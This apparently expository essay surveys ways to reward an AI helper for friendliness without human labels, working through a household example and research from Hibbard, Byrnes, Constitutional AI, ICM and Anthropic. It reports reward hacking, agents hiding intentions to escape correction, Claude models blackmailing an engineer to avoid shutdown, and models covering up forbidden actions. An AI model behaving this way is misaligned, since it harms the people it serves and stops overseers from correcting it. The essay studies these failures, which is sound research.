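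Answers need interpreting too. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that people don't always report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can influence the answer. If Ana doesn't want to be a burden, she may say she is fine. Her answer describes what she wants and doesn't rate the helper, so a reward based on it still counts as label-free in the narrow sense. Her answer would be a label if she said the helper was wrong to open the door and the designer used this to adjust the reward.

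All these methods assume that Ana has a settled preference to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that some values can't be measured on a common scale, in which case the "true" reward in an assistance game doesn't exist. A helper may be unsure which reward Ana has but never consider that she might not have one. The objection matters little when she wants to leave her room, but it matters more when she is torn between living independently and moving closer to her family. A helper that treats her hesitation as noise would decide what she wants while she is still undecided.

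## Rewarding signs of other people's feelings

A person who hasn't decided what she wants may still look happy or miserable. A helper could therefore take its reward from Ana's face and voice instead of trying to work out her goals. It wouldn't need a list of candidate goals or a model of how she plans, but it would need a reliable detector of feelings, and its designer would have to assume that a person who looks happy is doing well.

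### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed this kind of reward for machines far more intelligent than people. He thought that fixed laws of robotics would fail because laws are always ambiguous and a superintelligent machine could find loopholes in them. Engineers would instead build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned permanently into more intelligent machines, which would gain reward when people were happy and lose it when they were unhappy. The machines could also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and be rewarded based on those predictions.

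Hibbard warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people. If Ana scores 0.7 and Ben 0.3, the average is 0.5, and it rises to 0.7 if Ben dies. He suggested a mother's love as the model, because a mother values each child and gives her energy where it is needed, but he didn't turn this into a formula. He also warned against machines that seek human company, since people sometimes want to be alone. Rewarding a machine when people want to be with it would encourage it to be good company without forcing itself on anyone.

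The recogniser has to learn from examples, which people usually label. In a 2003 mailing-list exchange with Hibbard, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, quoted a version of the proposal in which "human behavior experts" train the recogniser. Any mistakes in the experts' labels would carry over into the reward.

### Smiley faces

Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine with this reward might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces if its recogniser counted them as smiles. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face, which he argued even simple neural networks can learn to do.

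This reply overlooks the difference between what a machine knows and what it is rewarded for. An agent can know that a drawing isn't a person and still earn reward for it if the recogniser scores the drawing as a smile. In the 2001 design, engineers fix the recogniser in place before the machine becomes intelligent, so nothing the machine learns later corrects it. Hibbard's better reply, which Yudkowsky quotes, is that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build recognisers more accurate than people.

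Yudkowsky answers in *Magical Categories* that training examples can't settle what counts as a smile in cases unlike any of them. For example, there are 16 possible black-and-white images of four pixels, and 65,536 (2¹⁶) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If experts label ten of the images, 64 (2⁶) of those ways still fit every label. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible sortings is too large to write out. A learning program chooses among the sortings that fit its labels according to its built-in tendencies, which may not match what people want. If the training set contains no microscopic smiley faces, the labels don't rule out counting them as smiles.

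Real recognisers usually generalise far better than counting possibilities suggests, so the count does not show that a recogniser will fail. Hibbard could also add smiley faces to the training set as examples of what isn't a smile. The problem gets worse when an agent maximises the recogniser's score, because the agent will search for inputs that the recogniser scores too highly. Designers would have to think of those inputs before the agent found them.

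Yudkowsky argues that a second problem would remain even if the recogniser classified every human expression exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is powerful, it can fix people's faces in permanent smiles and make copies of them. In the 2003 exchange he suggested an easier method, a hypothetical drug he called "euphoride". Hibbard revised his proposal in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then produce things that resembled programmers agreeing.

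Suppose the helper in Ana's house has a smile meter that runs from 0 to 1 as its reward, and a fourth action, AMUSE, that locks Ana in her room and plays her amusing clips. HOLD scores 0.70 because Ana is pleased to get out but soon becomes absorbed in other things. AMUSE scores 0.95, although she can reach only one room and her payoff by her own standards is 0. That reading is accurate because she really is laughing, so AMUSE would still score highest on a better smile meter. More training examples would not stop the helper from choosing AMUSE, though they might stop it from holding a photograph of a smiling face up to the camera.

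### Measured signals that the user can adjust

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broader proposal in a 2025 book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on quantities that anyone can measure, such as health readings, exam results, income, energy use, pleasure and pain. A neural network would combine these signals into a reward that suits the user's goal. It might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for "improve my fitness", and exam results for "help me learn Spanish".

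The user could also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward in response. The agent would maximise the measured signals, while the network would choose the combination of signals that led to the best feedback. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of independent learning, so their method reduces the need for human ratings but doesn't remove it.

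In a podcast, Silver applied the idea to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He argued that if the system's overall goal was human well-being and it understood people's signs of distress, it would change its reward as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that much research remained.

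Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future reinforcement learning agents, thinks the plan would fail. In *“The Era of Experience” Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, Byrnes (2025) describes how a capable agent could raise each signal. It could force the user to exercise, strap the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase their hours of sleep, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. If the reward includes feedback or signs of happiness, the agent could force people to give good feedback or alter them so that they show more happiness.

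He thinks the second level of learning doesn't help if every available combination of signals leads to dangerous behaviour. Ana's house can show the strength and limits of this argument. Suppose the reward gives weight c to Ana's smile and weight 1 − c to the share of the 16 rooms she can reach, and that BLOCK scores 0.75 on the smile meter.

| Action | Ana's smile | Share of rooms Ana can reach | Reward at c = 0.5 | Reward at c = 0.9 |
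|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| BLOCK | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| AMUSE | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.86 |

BLOCK beats HOLD on both signals, so no value of c makes the helper choose HOLD. The helper blocks Ben's door when c is below about 0.82 and locks Ana in when c is higher. Ana's feedback can change c, but it can't make the helper choose HOLD. If the meter instead averages the two residents' smiles, and Ben scores 0.5 normally and 0.1 when the helper shuts him in, HOLD ranks first, but only when c is between about 0.74 and 0.78. A set of signals can therefore contain a good combination, and feedback might move c into this narrow range. This requires the designer to have included the right signals and the feedback to be honest.

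Byrnes accepts that designers today can often correct a bad reward by watching the agent, switching it off and trying again. He expects this to stop working when agents can plan well enough to foresee the correction and avoid it, for instance by hiding their intentions. His argument is therefore about agents much more capable than a household robot, and he offers no experiment to show when correction would stop working. He writes that a reward covering only the next hour would give an agent less reason to seize control, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

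### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes's own programme starts from the fact that people learn partly from built-in rewards, such as relief from pain, and often turn out kind. If researchers knew which of these rewards produce kindness, they might be able to copy them. Byrnes (2025), in *Social Drives 1*, divides people's social rewards into four types:

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
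|---|---|---|
| I see them as a friend | Sympathy Reward: I enjoy their pleasure and suffer from their distress | Approval Reward: I enjoy their good opinion and suffer from their bad one |
| I see them as an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: I enjoy picking a fight |

He traces all four to a single circuit deep in the brain, which is so far a hypothesis. He gives no formula, but his description amounts roughly to

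$$r = f \cdot m \cdot v$$

Here v is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, m is how important that person seems, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. An AI's designer could keep f positive, which would remove the two rewards in the bottom row.

A person can also get these rewards just by thinking. You feel bad about a friend's illness even when the friend is far away, and you may feel pleased an hour after a conversation when you realise that a remark was a compliment. Byrnes explains the purpose with the example of a large spider. If fear depended only on seeing the spider, you could feel better by closing your eyes. Closing them doesn't help because the brain's reward system also responds to the thought that a spider is nearby.

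*Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly every reward in the research literature is behaviorist, including the smile meter. Human social rewards also depend on what the person being rewarded is thinking, so an artificial version would need to read the agent's internal activity.

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on Technical Alignment via Human-like Social Drives*, describes three things that designers would have to build:

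1. The reward function must be able to find the agent's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting the agent watch many videos of people, after which programmers would search its internal activity for these concepts and label them.
2. The agent must use the concepts when it deals with people. Detectors for faces and speech could tell the reward function when the agent is attending to a person, and paying attention could earn a small reward of its own.
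3. The concepts must trigger reward. Videos are enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward needs real people who react to the agent, for example by saying "great!" when it solves a problem. A video classifier could decide whose approval counts.

Approval Reward therefore brings human judgement of the agent's conduct back into training. If Ana smiles at the helper for opening her door, she is in effect rating the helper. The reward becomes label-free only once the agent can imagine her approval. Byrnes also acknowledges that nobody has a complete model of human emotions, though one would help with the first step.

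### What the two rewards would produce

Byrnes expects a powerful agent with Sympathy Reward alone to maximise pleasure by whatever means worked best. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. AMUSE is a mild version of the same thing. In *Social Drives 1*, Byrnes writes that sympathy also gives people some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes. He thinks we mostly don't because Approval Reward gives us a stronger reason not to.

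Sympathy can also lead an agent to ignore suffering. If Ana's distress lowers the helper's reward only while the helper attends to her, the helper can raise its reward by pointing its camera elsewhere. Byrnes observes that people similarly look away, decide that the sufferer is unimportant or an enemy, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. He suggests that Approval Reward is one thing that keeps people from always doing this, since others admire compassion. The designer must also choose which beings should trigger sympathy.

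Approval Reward is meant to produce respect for other people's wishes, a habit of following social norms, and pride in being honest and helpful. It can also produce flattery and status-seeking. Byrnes warns that an agent seeking immediate approval will tell people what they like to hear, and that one seeking their eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them.

He therefore wants both rewards, in the right proportions. Sympathy will overwhelm everything else if it is strong enough and have no effect if it is weak enough, so he argues that some strength in between should be useful without taking over. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right strength.

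For example, the reward could be the smile meter's reading plus w times Ana's approval of the helper's action, where w is a weight. Suppose she rates HOLD at +0.5 and, knowing who locked her in, rates AMUSE at −0.8. HOLD then scores 0.70 + 0.5w and AMUSE scores 0.95 − 0.8w, so the helper chooses HOLD over AMUSE if w is above about 0.19. But this works only if Ana knows what the helper did.

An agent might also fail more slowly. If it wanted people to feel pleasure and also wanted to follow their norms, it might gradually change the norms until people accepted a life of drugged bliss. Byrnes considers the reply that an agent with foresight would notice the pattern and disapprove of it as people would, but concludes that this failure is possible, though not inevitable.

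### Can approval restrain an agent that nobody can catch?

A designer might plan to penalise an agent for lying. Byrnes (2025), in *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design*, points out that the penalty can apply only when somebody detects the lie, so in practice the agent is penalised for getting caught. The same is true of Ana's approval. Suppose that, if she doesn't find out who locked her door, she believes it jammed and is grateful for the clips, which she rates at +0.3. With w = 0.5 and a probability p that she finds out, AMUSE scores

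$$0.95 + 0.5\,(0.3(1-p) - 0.8p) = 1.10 - 0.55p$$

HOLD scores 0.95, so the helper locks Ana in whenever p is below about 0.27. A more capable helper would be better at keeping p low.

In *Notes on Technical Alignment via Human-like Social Drives*, Byrnes presents both sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist sees approval as a way for people of similar power to restrain each other. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, which deters him because it could happen. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could make plans so secure that being caught was inconceivable, and then nothing would restrain it. The pessimist adds that people often behave badly when they have unchecked power over others.

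The optimist replies that approval also creates motives that don't depend on consequences. People try to live up to what a religious figure or even a cartoon character would think of them, and nobody can win a cartoon character's approval by brainwashing it. Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public when he is confident he is right. The optimist concludes that Byrnes is protecting his image of himself as honest and correct, more than his standing with others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades, as an example of a powerful person who stayed level-headed.

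A thought experiment in *Reward Function Design* supports the optimist. An all-powerful being offers you a button that will put an annoying speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV. You press it, and nobody will ever know. Each day the offer gets worse, until the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a cup of bubble tea. Almost anyone would refuse, even though they still couldn't be caught. Byrnes expects an AI with a behaviourist reward to become more willing to break rules, because training would strengthen that tendency each time it broke one unnoticed and gained by it.

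Under the optimist's version of approval, the helper in the house would imagine what Ana would think if she knew everything. Choosing AMUSE would then reduce the helper's reward by 0.8w, whatever the value of p. With w = 0.5, AMUSE would score 0.55, below HOLD's 0.95.

It is hard to keep the helper imagining Ana's disapproval when the real Ana never finds out what it did. If training keeps adjusting the helper's idea of her approval to match her actual reactions, the helper will learn that secret acts bring no disapproval. If training stops adjusting that idea, it may become outdated as the world changes and the helper learns new concepts. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable and has no solution. He thinks some motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up in a particular way.

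Byrnes suggests one such way, based on the idea that people often come to take pride in something because they already enjoy it. A man who loves wine, for example, will tend to admire other wine lovers and then become proud of his own expertise. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes prefers this to making the AI admire particular people and seek their approval, because seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest. He would use the resulting AI to advise people on how to deal with more dangerous AIs. Although he calls this his favourite plan, he also says he hates it and expects it to fail.

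Nobody has built an agent with these rewards. The case for them depends on introspection, a proposed brain circuit and examples from human life, but there are also many examples of people corrupted by power.

### Reusing the agent's own values

Researchers have tested simpler ways to make an agent treat another's situation like its own. Yoshida and Man, for example, tied an agent's condition to its partner's distress. Bart Bussmann, Jacqueline Heinerman and Joel Lehman tried another approach in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019). Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the return an agent can expect from each action. Their agent also uses this network to estimate how good it would be to be in another agent's position, and it takes that estimate into account when choosing actions. In two small grid worlds, this reduced the harm the agent did to others. The method needs no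 emotion detector or labels, but it shares a weakness with Mohamed and colleagues' self-referenced preferences: a helper that loses no reward from being locked in would not count AMUSE as harmful. In *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Manisha Senadeera and colleagues (2022) avoid this by inferring the other agent's reward from its behaviour, but their method therefore has the difficulties of preference inference.

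Self-other overlap changes an agent's internal activity, not its reward. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to process pairs of prompts similarly when the prompts differed only in whether they concerned the model itself or someone else. In the main test, a would-be burglar asks which room to enter, and the model can lie to protect a valuable object.

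| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100% | 2.7% |

The drop is large, but the test measures honesty rather than kindness. Many people would think lying to the burglar is friendlier to the owner. A helper also needs to keep track of some differences between itself and Ana, because she gets hungry and lonely and it doesn't.

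In *Value Internalization* (2024), Frieda Rong and Max Kleiman-Weiner studied what happens when an agent stops receiving approval. A simulated caregiver rewards the agent for good behaviour, and the agent learns a model that predicts those rewards. When the caregiver leaves, the model supplies the rewards instead. Agents with such a model kept the behaviour they had been taught and carried it over to new tasks, while agents without one unlearned it. In a setting with several agents, those with a model also learned to help others. However, if an agent had learned the caregiver's values incompletely, it exploited the errors in its model, and the caregiver was no longer there to correct it.

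## Having a language model judge friendliness

A language model can rate the agent for as long as training lasts, which a human caregiver can't do. It has learned from many accounts of people being kind, cruel, helpful and intrusive, so it can often tell, without a list of approved actions or a smile detector, which of two actions most people would call friendlier. If a designer describes HOLD and BLOCK to it and mentions what happens to Ben, it will probably rate HOLD as friendlier, even though nobody has written Ben's payoff into a formula.

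### Feedback from written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version of this method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They first checked that language models could judge well enough. On 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the largest models judged almost as well as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when the language models reasoned step by step.

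Bai and colleagues then wrote 16 principles about harm. One of them asks for the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Training went through six steps:

1. A model that people had trained only to be helpful answered a request designed to provoke a harmful reply, such as how to hack into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The model criticised its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. It did this four times for each request.
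3. A new model learned to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The new model wrote two answers to each request.
5. A separate language model, the feedback model, read both answers and one principle, and gave a probability that each answer was the better one.
6. A preference model learned to score answers from these probabilities, and reinforcement learning trained the assistant to raise its score.

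The last two steps otherwise follow the method of Christiano and colleagues, so if the feedback model gives HOLD a 90 per cent chance of being better than BLOCK, the preference model learns to score HOLD about 2.2 points higher.

Only the labels about harm came from the language model:

| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of harmlessness | 182,831 from a language model |
| Comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 from people |
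| Requests designed to provoke harm | 42,496 from people, 140,335 from a language model |
| Principles and worked examples | The researchers |
| Final evaluation | More than 18,000 comparisons by people |

The reward for harmlessness was therefore label-free in the narrow sense, but the reward for helpfulness was not.

In the final evaluation, people found the assistant less harmful than one trained entirely on human labels, and equally helpful. It also hardly ever dodged a question. The comparison is not quite fair, because Bai and colleagues told the evaluators to prefer answers that engaged with the question, whereas the people who supplied the earlier labels had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasive answers. The experiment shows that a language model with clear instructions can do better than people with poor ones, but not that it would do better than people with equally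 clear instructions.

### Pleasing the judge

When Bai and colleagues trained the assistant for too long, it learned habits that scored well but made its answers worse. It responded too harshly to harmful requests, and most of those responses included stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When somebody asked whether white people were superior to other races, the assistant correctly said no, then told the questioner that they were valuable exactly as they were. Kind sentences probably help an answer in most comparisons, so the assistant learned to overuse them. A household helper trained with this kind of judge might learn to tell Ben how much it cares about him while it shuts his door.

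Several changes seemed to help, although Bai and colleagues mostly judged this by reading samples. They reworded principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 principles instead of one. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the assistant trained on them gave more extreme answers. Restricting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent worked better. A label of 99 per cent corresponds to a gap of 4.6 points between the two answers' scores, and a label of 60 per cent to a gap of 0.4. With the smaller gap, the better answer still ranks first and the assistant gains less by giving extreme answers, but it continues to gain something from using any phrase that the judge overrates.

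### From 16 principles to a constitution

Bai and colleagues described their principles as fairly ad hoc and thought that a wider group of people should develop better ones. Anthropic now uses a much longer constitution, a 20,000-word description of Claude's values and character. Its authors include Anthropic staff and several Claude models. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws* how the company uses it in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. A longer document can cover more situations like Ben's, but the model must interpret more text, and people have to check that it interprets the text as they intended.

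A language model can also supply labels for a particular moral theory. For *MoralReason*, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the action that best fitted each of three theories, utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics, in 680 dilemmas. A small model then earned reward for matching these choices and the reasoning behind them. On dilemmas it had not seen, its agreement with the chosen theory, scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for duty-based ethics. The score measures agreement with Claude's reading of each theory, so if Claude misread one, the small model would get credit for repeating the mistake.

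### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reduced the written guidance to a short description of the task. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with unlabelled claims such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It searches for a set of true and false labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. The score of a labelled set D is

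$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. P is the probability a pretrained model assigns to that label given all the other labelled claims, and I(D) is the number of contradictions. Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50.

Suppose there are four claims: HOLD is friendlier than BLOCK, knocking is friendlier than barging in, and the reverse of each. The scores below are for three ways of labelling these claims, using invented probabilities.

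| Labelling | Probability of each label, given the rest | α × sum of logs | Contradictions | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD and knocking are friendlier | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| BLOCK and barging in are friendlier | 0.60 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| All four claims are true | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The second labelling is as consistent as the first, but it scores much lower because the model has learned how people use the word "friendlier". The helper that Armstrong and Mindermann described couldn't rule out a reversed reward because its only evidence was behaviour, whereas ICM also uses the meanings of words.

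The third labelling is absurd but has the highest score. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, and even so the penalty is too small to matter. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so their search removes them directly:

1. It picks eight claims at random and gives them random labels.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
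3. If two labels contradict each other, it tries every consistent pair of labels for those claims and chooses the pair with the highest U.
4. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls by an amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where T shrinks as the search goes on.

With the paper's settings, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 1 about 90 per cent of the time at the start and 46 per cent of the time after 1,000 steps. It can also revisit claims it has already labelled, so it can recover from a bad start. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

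### How the labels compare with human ones

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on the labels from ICM, on existing labels and on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model. The existing labels came from individual human raters in the helpfulness task and from the correct answers in the other tasks. The table gives each trained model's accuracy.

| Task | Existing labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
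|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The third task is closest to judging friendliness. ICM did slightly better than the human labels on this task, but still disagreed with the majority of four human raters about a third of the time. Without the rule against contradictions, the search almost always gave every claim in this task the same label. In the fourth task, people were right only 60 per cent of the time, so ICM can draw out abilities that human raters lack.

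Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on the labels and used it to train an assistant based on the commercial model Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did about as well on average as one trained on Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. However, the scores came from another reward model, not from people. In a direct test of the reward models, the one trained on ICM labels did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels, though it beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 per cent.

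The method fails when the model has no information about what the designer means. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a preference for poems that mention the sun and asking only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. They designed the task to be impossible, but a helper would face similar tasks in Ana's house. If she likes her door shut on Sunday mornings, a model can't infer this from what people in general find friendly, so the helper would still have to watch her or ask her.

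### Moral judgement without moral labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied ICM to everyday moral questions, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels agreed with human judgements at least 81 per cent of the time for all four models. It also reduced bias. On questions about whether 213 groups of people had various human rights, ICM made errors in 4.1 per cent of cases, compared with 9.9 per cent for chat models. It helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

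Results varied with the kind of question. With the smallest Llama model, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent on common-sense morality, but only from 52 to 60 per cent on utilitarian questions. The utilitarian questions ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, and a helper has to make similar comparisons to decide how much Ana gains and Ben loses.

Alizadeh and colleagues then built a reward from the labels. ICM labelled 4,000 examples, and a first reward model trained on these labelled the rest of a set of about 199,000. The final reward model was right 71.3 to 75.4 per cent of the time, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels. They used each reward model to train a policy for 10,000 episodes, and the policy trained without human labels won 71.7 per cent of the comparisons between the two. They don't say who or what judged the comparisons. If the judge was the reward model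 trained without human labels, we would expect the policy trained with that model to win.

### Training on the model's own confidence

A model can also generate its own reward during training. With majority voting, it answers the same question many times and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the most common one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared this with four rewards based on the model's confidence. They show that, if p is the probability of the most common answer, the best response to a majority-vote reward raises it to

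$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β here sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, then 83, then 93 per cent. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the model becomes certain of whatever it was already inclined to say. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar result.

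He and colleagues tested this on maths problems with a small Qwen model. At first, majority voting worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they could find, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Some rewards for confidence led to very short answers and others to endless repetition.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained by majority vote on science questions correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that collapsed under confidence rewards in maths also got worse at coding and general knowledge, while those that collapsed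 under majority voting kept about the same skills in those areas.

Training does not collapse in every setting. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), earlier experiments were stable with 128 or fewer training problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The paper traces collapse to changes that many problems share, and removing these changes prevented it. He et al. also found that training on six problems the model mostly got wrong taught it to solve two others. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when such training works.

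He et al. expect more from rewards based on an outside check, such as running a program or verifying a proof. Friendliness has no such check. If a model tends to favour the user over the bystander, training it on its own majority vote would strengthen that tendency. ICM is less exposed to this because it fixes the labels before the assistant starts training. The assistant therefore can't raise its reward by agreeing with itself, though it can still exploit errors in the reward model.

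### Which training carries over to new situations

A helper will meet situations that its judge never rated, so it matters whether good behaviour carries over. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved:

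| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the larger set of examples, and used about one twenty-eighth of the text. It did so even though the user faces the dilemma in the advice data and Claude only advises. It also improved behaviour in a broader audit. Training directly on situations like the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so it could hide a problem without solving it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable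 AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Language models did most of the judging and writing for this training. Kutasov and colleagues used a language model to select the examples of resisting temptation, and got worse results when they used Anthropic's usual preference model instead. They think the preference model was a poor judge of good behaviour in these scenarios, which were unlike ordinary chats.

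Other studies also found that training can carry over to new situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained models on documents discussing how they should behave. Two models trained on different documents could then learn different values from the same further training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a new benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers. But this approach needs a benchmark that measures the failure, and nobody has one for friendliness as a whole.

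Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The poor generalisation is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, whose most direct training also failed to generalise. Their successes come from a limited set of tests on older models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward.

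### Understanding friendliness and rewarding it

There is good evidence that language models already understand friendliness, so a designer might tell one to reward it and consider the specification problem solved. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised advice that improved its own behaviour, so it could describe good conduct better than it practised it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) goes further and would probably trust the considered values of an earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, over those of an average person, but expresses serious worry about future models.

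A model can understand that an action is wrong and still take it. Before training, a Claude model in one blackmail test wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and carried it out anyway. A separate judge model might have given the plan a low score, but, like a smile detector, it would become less reliable once an agent was trained to raise that score. Kutasov and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by training Claude to imitate selected texts. A helper trained by reinforcement learning would keep trying new plans, and could find bad ones that the judge scores highly.

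Suppose the judge mistakenly gives top marks to one unfriendly plan in 100, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one unfriendly plan gets top marks is about 5 per cent if the helper tries five, and over 99 per cent if it tries 500. Halving the judge's error rate would lower the second figure only to 92 per cent. A judge can therefore be good enough to choose between a few suggestions and still fail as the reward for a long training run.

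Like Ana's approval, the judge's rating depends on what the judge knows about the helper's actions. If the helper reports only that it freed Ana's door, even a judge that understands friendliness perfectly could prefer BLOCK. Reading the helper's reasoning might reveal what happened to Ben, but Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

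## Deciding whose interests count

Even with accurate information about what happened to Ben, a judge needs a rule for how much his loss matters, and no source of reward supplies one. A designer who writes the reward by hand picks the weights for Ana and Ben. If the helper counts options, infers preferences or reads faces, somebody still has to decide whose options, preferences or faces to include. People face the same problem. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes observes that someone strongly moved by one person's distress may help that person at another's expense.

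When a language model is the judge, its written principles determine whose interests count. Anthropic lists three "principals" for Claude to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. The interests of third parties mainly limit that help. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces a passage of Claude's constitution that compares Claude to a contractor who serves the client but follows the safety codes that protect everyone else. Under this passage, Claude should consider how many people a harm affects, whether they consented, and whether Claude causes it directly, but these factors have no set weights. They are enough to rule out BLOCK, which harms Ben directly and without his consent, but they are less useful if holding Ana's door would keep Ben waiting for a minute.

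### Measuring harm to a bystander

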